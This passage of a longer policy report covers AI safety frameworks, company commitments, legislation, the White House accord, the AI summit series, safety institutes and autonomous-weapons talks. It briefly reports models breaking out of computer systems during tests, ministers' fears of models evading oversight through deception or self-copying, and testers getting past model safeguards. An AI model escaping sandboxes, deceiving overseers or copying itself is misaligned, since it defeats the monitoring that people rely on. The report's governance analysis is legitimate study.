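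Under SaferAI's method, a company first states the probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then chooses a measurable indicator of the risk and pairs it with a measurable safeguard. In a hypothetical example, if a model enables untrained people to complete more than 20 percent of the steps in making a dangerous virus, the company's filters must block at least 99.9 percent of requests for such help. If they can't, the company stops. Anyone with the test results could tell whether the company had kept its promise.

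All twelve frameworks fell far short, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Companies often set thresholds using words such as "severe" and gave no way to measure them. Most used phrases like "may consider" to keep discretion over major steps such as a pause. Several judged their risks relative to their competitors' risks, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its promises.

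These scores are probably too harsh. SaferAI's criteria came from an earlier proposal by a group that included Siméon Campos, one of the six scorers, so a low score partly means that a company wrote a different kind of document from the one SaferAI recommends. Stelling and colleagues also scored what companies had written rather than what they did. But the criticism of the thresholds doesn't depend on SaferAI's preferences. The Seoul text states that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", and The Midas Project had also found the thresholds vague.

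### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. The release had no model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google published a short card about three weeks later and a longer technical report at the end of April.

That August, 60 British MPs and peers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. They objected that people had been using the model for weeks before Google published any safety information, and that the first card gave little detail about outside testing. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that outside testers, among them the British institute, had examined the model. In the spring it had argued that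 the March release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available, which happened in June.

Google has the better case on the wording. The Seoul commitments require "public transparency" about how a company carries them out, but they don't say it must publish anything by the day of a release. They require a company to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing its models, so a company that used no outside testers could comply by saying so.

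The MPs and peers were right about the purpose of publishing safety information, which is most useful before a model is in wide use. Calling a model experimental doesn't make it safer, and Google had opened this model to non-paying users within days. A requirement to publish on the day of release would have prevented the argument, but neither host government had asked for one or appointed anybody to rule on complaints, so each side could keep insisting it was right.

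### How companies rewrote their frameworks in 2026

Anthropic had the best grade from The Midas Project and the best score from SaferAI, but on 24 February 2026 it dropped the promise that made its framework unusual. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy set the safeguards required at each level of capability and committed the company to pause if it could not keep risk acceptable. The new policy has no such automatic trigger. An executive said it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

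Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the trigger with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with outside review, and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) presented the changes as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded that safety commitments from AI companies were worthless.

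Anthropic's argument has some force, because a pause by one careful company might let less careful ones take the lead. But Anthropic already had plenty of competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company. The Seoul text also makes no exception for what competitors do. It lets a company change how it meets the commitments if it explains why, as Anthropic did, but that hardly covers giving up one of them. The new risk reports improve on the old pledge in one way, because outsiders can examine them routinely, whereas nobody could have tested the pledge until an emergency. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July.

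OpenAI began rewriting its own framework in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's Astra model had come close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The spending on monitoring shows that OpenAI was doing more than writing documents, but it was also changing its rules just as a model was nearing one of their limits. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that unless companies record and justify each change, outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible update from a weaker promise.

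### From promise to legal duty

A company that ignored the Seoul commitments risked only bad publicity. Legislators and officials have since made safety frameworks part of the law in Europe and two American states.

| Text | What happens to the framework | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Company publishes it | None |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Company gives it to the EU's AI Office | For breaking the AI Act itself, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
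| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Large developer publishes it and must follow it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Large developer publishes it, from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU code is voluntary, but it gives companies a straightforward way to show that they are obeying the AI Act. Its signatories must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and go ahead with a model only if its risk stays within that level. This is very close to what the companies promised in Seoul.

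California's law requires developers to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights", a phrase that appears in both the White House and Seoul texts. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. The Seoul text also asked for reasons but set no deadline. In its findings, the legislature also notes that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. This is good evidence that the drafters built on the companies' promises, but it doesn't show that they relied on the Seoul text in particular. They could have taken the phrase from the White House text and the idea of a framework from Anthropic, which published its first one in September 2023.

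The dates also suggest that Seoul was not essential. Three months before the summit, Scott Wiener introduced his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed. It required developers to write a safety protocol and follow it. EU negotiators agreed in December 2023 that developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks. Governments gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, coincidentally the day the companies made their promises in Seoul. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought her state's bill close to the California law, so that law is the most direct source of its wording.

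Legislators would very probably have required safety plans without the Seoul summit, but the summit made it easier for them. By 2025 a dozen companies had published frameworks, so the industry could hardly claim that publishing them was impossible. Mistral AI, which had missed the Seoul deadline, signed the EU code when faced with the prospect of legal penalties. Meta had published a framework but refused to sign the code.

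Because the California law lets the state fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company's lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague. The law limits this by listing subjects that every framework must cover, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will matter well beyond the state.

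### The White House accord of September 2026

The federal government has stayed with voluntary promises. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets companies submit new models for government review before release. Fudan University's *The Boundaries of “Voluntary”* (2026) reports that people in the industry objected to a longer review period in earlier drafts, and that the final text then capped it at 30 days. The order is close to what companies agreed to at Bletchley Park, but with a time limit.

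That summer several companies disclosed that their models had broken into or reached outside computer systems during tests. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 and 2024 promises, were not among the six companies.

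*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the accord mentions possible future laws, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

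The signed text set no deadlines. Officials met the companies again on 3 December and agreed on some, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee.

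The accord addresses a gap, because seven of the twelve frameworks in SaferAI's study scored zero on internal audit. Its deadlines are also much shorter than the nine months that companies had after Seoul. But a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. They will report to the board, so the public may not learn what they find. In January, outsiders can check whether each company has an auditor, but they may have no way to judge whether the company's controls work.

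### Shared limits and antitrust law

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a more demanding kind of promise. They wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The limits would rise over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggested measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

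To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each actual next word. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, perplexity is the nth root of 1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ). A model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, the square root of 16. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. A single number like this would avoid the vagueness of the Seoul thresholds.

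Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That training can make a model much better at writing software, for example, without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more powerful. This is a serious flaw in the measure, but the proposal might still work with a better one.

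A shared limit also raises a legal problem, because American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They claimed that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. The reasoning is that customers get less for their money if competitors agree to improve their products more slowly.

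The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement. Executives can make similar speeches without having agreed on anything, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behaviour alone is not enough to sustain such a claim. A signed limit on capabilities would remove that defence. Good intentions might not help the companies much. In 1978 the court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. A president's approval would not reliably protect the companies either, since the court decided in 1940 that encouragement from officials did not excuse oil companies that had fixed prices.

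The Seoul commitments carry much less legal risk, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides alone what to do when a model reaches them. But this puts a cautious company at a disadvantage to competitors with looser thresholds, which is why Anthropic said it could not keep its pledge to pause. The accord should also be fairly safe legally, since hiring an auditor doesn't hold back anyone's products. However, the six companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they will need to be careful about what they discuss.

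Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks on safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help with audits and shared tests, but it would probably not be enough for an agreement to stop at a certain level of capability, the kind of restriction most suspect under antitrust law.

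A law would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same rule have not made an agreement with one another, and they are free to lobby for the rule together. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for such legislation and the steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily. Microsoft, which signed both the 2023 and 2024 commitments, now wants governments to test the most advanced models before release. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that "it is time to make that testing mandatory under the rule of law".

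## Creating permanent bodies: the AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

To make AI testing mandatory, as Microsoft now wants, governments need staff who know how to do it. Hardly any government had such staff before 2023. The AI summits that began in November 2023 gave governments an occasion to set up testing institutes and commission a regular review of the scientific evidence. Most of these bodies still exist, some under new names, although the focus of the summits has largely shifted from catastrophic risk to investment and wider access to AI.

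### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called the first summit to work out the next steps towards safe frontier AI. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that about 150 people attended on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration, as did the European Union. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. It mentions cyberattacks, biotechnology and loss of control, but commits nobody to a specific rule.

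On the second day, leaders of ten countries and the EU met AI companies without China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the resulting plan for governments to help test new models. Some participants suggested stronger measures, such as having governments presume a model dangerous until its developer proved otherwise, or test models during training. The group agreed to return to these ideas at the next two summits, in South Korea and France.

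Several results of the Bletchley summit came out in the week before it began. Britain published a paper on AI risks on 25 October, Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute on 26 October, and seven companies published safety policies on 27 October. Ministers later told the UK Parliament that they had encouraged companies to publish these policies in the run-up to the summit. A summit gives officials a deadline for having something to announce, which may matter as much as the discussion.

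South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces the summit's three texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that made innovation and inclusivity goals alongside safety. They also signed a statement of intent to link their safety institutes in a network. The next day, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement. The Independent reported that China took part in the talks but did not sign the statement.

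The ministers described the dangers more specifically than the Bletchley declaration had. They described models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. In Seoul, companies made their own promises about thresholds.

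### The refusals in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron had a different purpose for his AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, which he used to attract investment to France. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, and France announced more than €109 billion in investment. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. In it, they praised the first two summits' work on safety but did not mention the thresholds that ministers had promised to work on.

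The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different stated reasons. American officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. *The Times* reported that they had also asked for no mention of existential risk. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, repeats that account. The French hosts probably needed little persuading to leave out existential risk, since the summit's chief organiser, Anne Bouverot, dismissed such risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

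A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". The government also cited the "national interest", according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. The complaint about vagueness was fair, but a year later Britain endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that was even vaguer and had almost nothing on national security. Many observers suspected that Britain simply did not want to break with Washington. British officials denied this, but the New Delhi declaration makes the suspicion more plausible, because the United States signed it too.

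The Paris summit produced some new organisations, including Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest that started with pledges of $400 million. France and China also presented national AI safety bodies around the time of the summit. But some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on existing forums, such as those at the UN.

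### What 90 countries agreed to in New Delhi

India hosted the fourth summit, the first in a developing country, from 16 to 21 February 2026. The main aim was to spread the benefits of AI, and the agenda covered seven themes, including skills, science and access to computing power. Around 20 heads of state or government attended. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*.

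The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations just after the summit, so some must have joined later. The endorsers include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Of the countries at Bletchley Park, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing, and neither seems to have explained why.

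Agreement came easily because the declaration requires little of governments. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The declaration introduces a charter on spreading AI, a collection of successful uses for other countries to copy, a shared library of safety tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons, and a network of scientific institutions. But governments mostly "take note of" these projects, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging something without promising to support it. The text sets no budget or deadline for any of them.

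The summit also did little to shape the wording. When the leaders arrived, only the list of signatories was left to settle. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, is almost identical to the final text. The same had happened in Paris a year earlier. EU governments had the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) three days before that summit opened, and Transformer found that the final version matched a draft it had leaked.

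In New Delhi, companies also committed to sharing data on how people use AI and to testing their models in more languages. *Building Momentum*, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and campaign groups, credits the declaration with both ideas, but the declaration contains neither. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) covers both the companies' commitments and the declaration. Testing in more languages may be the more useful commitment, since a safeguard that works in English can fail in Hindi or Swahili.

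### Failure or a needed widening

The change of subject is easy to see in the texts.

| Summit | Endorsed by | Strongest wording on danger | Main plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Shared research on the risks of frontier AI |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | "severe risks", including help with weapons and evasion of human oversight | Thresholds for severe risk; cooperation between safety institutes |
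| Paris, 2025 | 61 countries and blocs | Risks to "information integrity" | Narrower digital divides; study of AI's effects on jobs and energy |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | "potential security aspects" | Voluntary sharing of tools, training and research |

The Bletchley declaration uses the word "risk" or "risks" 18 times. The New Delhi declaration never uses the words "risk", "harm" or "safety".

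Transformer, a publication about AI policy, called the Paris summit an embarrassing failure. The organisers had moved discussion of the new International AI Safety Report to a back room. Stuart Russell said ignoring catastrophic risk in the statement was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", and Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that it had abandoned the aims of Bletchley, but he thought trying to restore them at the next summit would be a mistake. He argued that a single meeting that tried to cover extreme risks, investment, inclusion and present-day harms would produce weak results on all of them. He wanted a separate process on security for the countries and experts closest to the most advanced models.

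The opposing view is that the Bletchley summit was too narrow. Only three African countries took part, and people who can't yet use AI in their own language have good reason to care about more than the dangers of the most advanced models. Partnership on AI welcomed the New Delhi summit because it included developing countries and raised the question of who owns the data and infrastructure. Fortune reported that many people had hoped the summit would help middle powers keep the benefits of AI from going mainly to a few American and Chinese companies.

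There is a strong argument for inviting more countries, but their presence doesn't explain why the risks disappeared from the texts. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Seoul ministerial statement, which had the most detailed warnings of any summit document, so developing countries were evidently willing to discuss weapons and loss of control. The warnings disappeared after France took over as host and Donald Trump returned to the White House, and those two changes explain this better than the larger number of countries does.

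Supporters of wider access have not gained much from the declarations either. The poorest countries got playbooks and voluntary principles. The investment figures are large, but companies build data centres where they expect to make money, and they would probably have announced most of these projects at other events.

### The safety institutes

The summits' most substantial products are the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The British one has the best claim to have changed something, but much of it existed before the Bletchley summit. Sunak's government set up a taskforce on advanced AI with an initial £100 million in April 2023, two months before it announced the summit. By November the taskforce had a chairman, the investor Ian Hogarth, and researchers already testing models. The government then turned it into the AI Safety Institute.

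Britain would therefore very probably have had a testing team without Bletchley. The summit made the team permanent sooner than it might otherwise have been, and gave the government a chance to ask companies for access to their models. An unknown taskforce would have found it harder to get the heads of the leading AI companies to publicly agree to give that access.

The American institute was also partly under way before the summit. On 30 October 2023 President Biden ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways of testing AI. Vice President Harris announced the institute in London two days later, as the summit opened. The summit very likely determined the date of the announcement, and perhaps the institute's name, but the agency would have needed staff for this work anyway. Congress provided up to $10 million for 2024, a small fraction of the British institute's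 budget, which later reached about £66 million a year.

The effect on other countries is easier to credit to the summits. Japan opened an institute in February 2024, and South Korea and Canada opened theirs that November, Canada's with C$50 million over five years. Singapore gave the job to an existing research centre in May 2024. Without the summits, so many governments would probably not have chosen the same kind of institute, with much the same name, within about a year, though they might still have created testing bodies as AI improved.

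The British institute has done the most visible work. It published free software for testing models, which other governments and companies now use. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models and had got past the safeguards of every one. Its testers took about ten minutes to break one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later. The institute probably deserves some credit for the improvement, because it had told developers about weaknesses before release, but this compares only two models, and the companies had their own reasons to improve.

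Neither founding institute still has "safety" in its name. Days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not work on bias or free speech. The institute kept its research on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so its work changed less than critics feared. In June 2025 the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to be the industry's main contact in government. The centre still tests models, including Chinese ones, for dangers to national security. Both institutes survived a change of government, which a summit promise might not have done.

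### The network between the institutes

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after the statement of intent in Seoul. They were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Some, such as Australia and Kenya, did not yet have an institute.

The network's main practical work has been joint testing, in which several members run the same tests on the same model and compare their results. A model's score can change if a tester words the question differently, lets the model use other tools, or marks the answers by another method. If two governments get different results, they need to know whether the model or the testing procedure caused the difference. Members have run three such exercises, which covered languages such as Swahili and Telugu and, in the third,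 AI agents that carry out tasks for a user.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. MLex, a news service on regulation, ran the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The AI Security Institute (2026) still lists the same ten members and links to a document on good practice they have published for model evaluators.

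The narrower remit has probably helped keep the United States in the network. The Trump administration has little interest in international rules on AI, but it can accept a group that works on measurement. This supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's case for small technical processes. But the network has no power over any company or government, and neither China nor India belongs to it.

### The International AI Safety Report

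At Bletchley Park, governments also backed a review of the scientific evidence on frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead it. People often compare the resulting International AI Safety Report with the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

Bengio and a group of researchers write the AI report, and a panel of experts nominated by about 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD comments on it. The writers decide what to change, whereas at the IPCC governments approve the summary line by line. Governments therefore can't weaken the AI report's conclusions, but they don't have to accept them either. The report describes evidence and disagreements about general-purpose AI and does not recommend policies.

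An interim edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Annual publication is slow for this subject. The writers finished the 2025 edition in early December 2024, but OpenAI then announced much better results from a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note at the front. The team published two short updates between the full editions, in October and November 2025.

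Governments have often said that they would use the report. In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU said they intended to draw on it to "guide and align" their policies. There is less evidence that they did so. The Singapore Consensus based its research priorities partly on the report. The experts whose advice shaped California's safety law also cited it and used its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole.

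That does connect Bletchley to a statute, but only weakly. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, one of the lead writers of the California report, had also worked on the international one, so he knew the evidence anyway. The law's main requirements also do not depend on that way of sorting risks. The international report probably made it easier for officials to rely on a claim without defending it themselves. Nobody has yet identified a policy that a government adopted only because of it.

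Political support has also weakened. The United States backed the 2025 edition but withheld support from the 2026 one. The New Delhi declaration, adopted about two weeks after the 2026 edition came out, doesn't mention it.

### The Oxford proposals

Shortly before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) suggested how to stop the series from drifting. This memo for Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative followed a workshop with organisers of earlier summits. Its 30 authors included Bengio, several Chinese researchers and Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI. They called the first two summits successful, though some of them were assessing their own work.

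They thought the summits had done well because they focused on the most advanced AI, which no other international forum did, and because each one gave governments and companies a deadline. But each host chose the guests and the agenda, and nobody else was responsible for following up earlier promises. A future host might know or care less about AI safety than Britain had. More forums were also competing for ministers' attention.

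Velasco and colleagues proposed splitting the summit into two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI. Its members might be the EU and 15 leading countries, including the United States and China, with the main AI companies as participants or observers. Track 2 would cover the wider benefits of AI and include many more countries. A small permanent staff would keep records and check on promises. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together as a troika, and a committee of Track 1 members would maintain a plan covering several years.

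| Proposal | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep the focus on advanced AI | Not adopted |
| Two tracks with different members | Not adopted |
| Small permanent staff | Not adopted |
| Three successive hosts plan together | Partly, through informal cooperation |
| Countries vote on hosts two years ahead | Partly: the 2028 host is known, but apparently without a vote |
| A summit every year, with technical meetings of ministers in between | Not adopted: 16 months separate New Delhi and Geneva |

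Cooperation between hosts is the clearest progress. Switzerland prepared its bid for 2027 in close collaboration with India, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo reported that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, confirmed in New Delhi that Geneva would be next and said he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028. But hosts have an obvious reason to talk to one another even if nobody advises it, so this is poor evidence that the memo had any influence.

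A permanent staff would have made it harder for governments at the Paris summit to overlook the thresholds promised in Seoul, because it would have had to report on them. It probably couldn't have made Macron or Vance want to discuss them. Velasco and colleagues acknowledged this problem, writing that political will would matter more than any particular design. Partnership on AI has since promised to track what governments agreed at each summit. That is an inexpensive substitute for a secretariat, but governments can ignore an outside organisation more easily than their own staff.

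### Preparations for Geneva

The fifth summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo centre, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe" use of AI. The word "safe" has returned, but without any reference to catastrophe or frontier models.

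In August 2026 the government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN for ten years, to lead the work. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political outcome. In September Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, was confident of success, although Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) called the budget rather small.

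Anyone may propose a preparatory event. One official event, C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), was a November conference near Lausanne on how countries could depend less on American and Chinese AI. Such events will bring in more people, but they are not the technical meetings of ministers that the Oxford memo recommended. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), based on a public consultation, advised the Swiss to be open about how they choose participants and how suggestions affect the results. It also recommended that the summit focus on putting existing agreements into practice.

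The Swiss government says it wants partnerships and initiatives that outlast the summit, but its published plans do not yet name any. Gerhard Andrey, a member of the Swiss parliament, wrote in November that Geneva must not end with just a nice group photo (Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*). With less than seven months left, the hosts still have time to settle on a specific result, but both earlier drafts show that they will need to do so well before June.

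### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a more formal alternative, consisting of an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from any one country. Each year the panel must report on the evidence, without prescribing policies, and present its findings at the dialogue.

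This resembles Bengio's International AI Safety Report, and Bengio is a member of the panel. But Britain commissioned that report and could stop paying for it, whereas the UN panel has a mandate from the General Assembly and does not need a new host to take an interest each year. That mandate also made the panel's start slower and more political. After the September 2024 agreement to create it, settling its rules took almost a year and choosing its members took another six months.

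The first dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, in the same week as two other large UN technology meetings. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that representatives of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants attended. That is almost twice as many countries as endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Rösti spoke for about 40 governments that work together on internet freedom. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he called for AI firmly rooted in human rights and warned of arbitrary surveillance and disinformation.

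The dialogue's main output is a non-binding summary of the discussion. No government seems to have changed a policy because of it, but it is too early to expect much. The next dialogue is due in New York in 2027, and the discussions will feed into a UN review of digital cooperation.

The UN process is a clear improvement for governments that were not invited to Bletchley Park. It is less promising as a way to manage the most advanced models, because the United States, which has most of the leading developers, opposes it. When the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries, including China, voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. A week later the American government endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which did not call on it to take any action.

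## Bringing together experts from rival states

The United States could vote against the UN's scientific panel on AI but could not stop it, because the General Assembly decides by majority. In the UN's talks on autonomous weapons, by contrast, any member state can block a text by objecting. Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty that has 128 member states and restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers.

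Experts from rival countries also meet informally in track-two dialogues, where scientists, academics and retired officials talk without representing their governments. They can try out an idea that their government would reject if it came from a diplomat. But they cannot commit anyone to it, so their influence depends on whether somebody in power listens.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

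An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can find and attack targets without further human action. States in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held informal expert meetings on such weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then created a group of governmental experts, which has met since 2017. Most of the group's members are diplomats, military officers and lawyers who speak for their states.

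In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles from the group. One confirms that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. Another requires humans to stay responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (quoted in Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). Hardly any government had claimed otherwise, so the principles were easy to accept. In 2012, before the first expert meeting, the Pentagon had ordered that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it kept that phrase when it revised the order in 2023.

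Agreeing on whether to write new rules was much harder. A conference in December 2021 failed to agree on negotiating them. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, names the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the states opposed. Two years later the members told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so a state could help draft rules without conceding that they would ever bind it.

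Much of the drafting was about definitions. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets by themselves. They feared that leaving out "identify" would make it cover ordinary guided missiles too. Most other states thought that selecting a target includes identifying it, and that the extra word might exclude too much. Bruun and colleagues think such disputes reflect each state's interest in how many kinds of weapon the rules would cover.

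The research priorities from the 2015 Puerto Rico conference included how to define "meaningful human control" over weapons, as Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* noted at the time. By 2025 most states had accepted that autonomous weapons need "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but governments still disagreed about what this obliged them to do. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross argued that the laws of war already require it, while the United States considered it useful guidance and not a legal duty.

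Still, support for negotiating grew. In September 2025, 42 states called the group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

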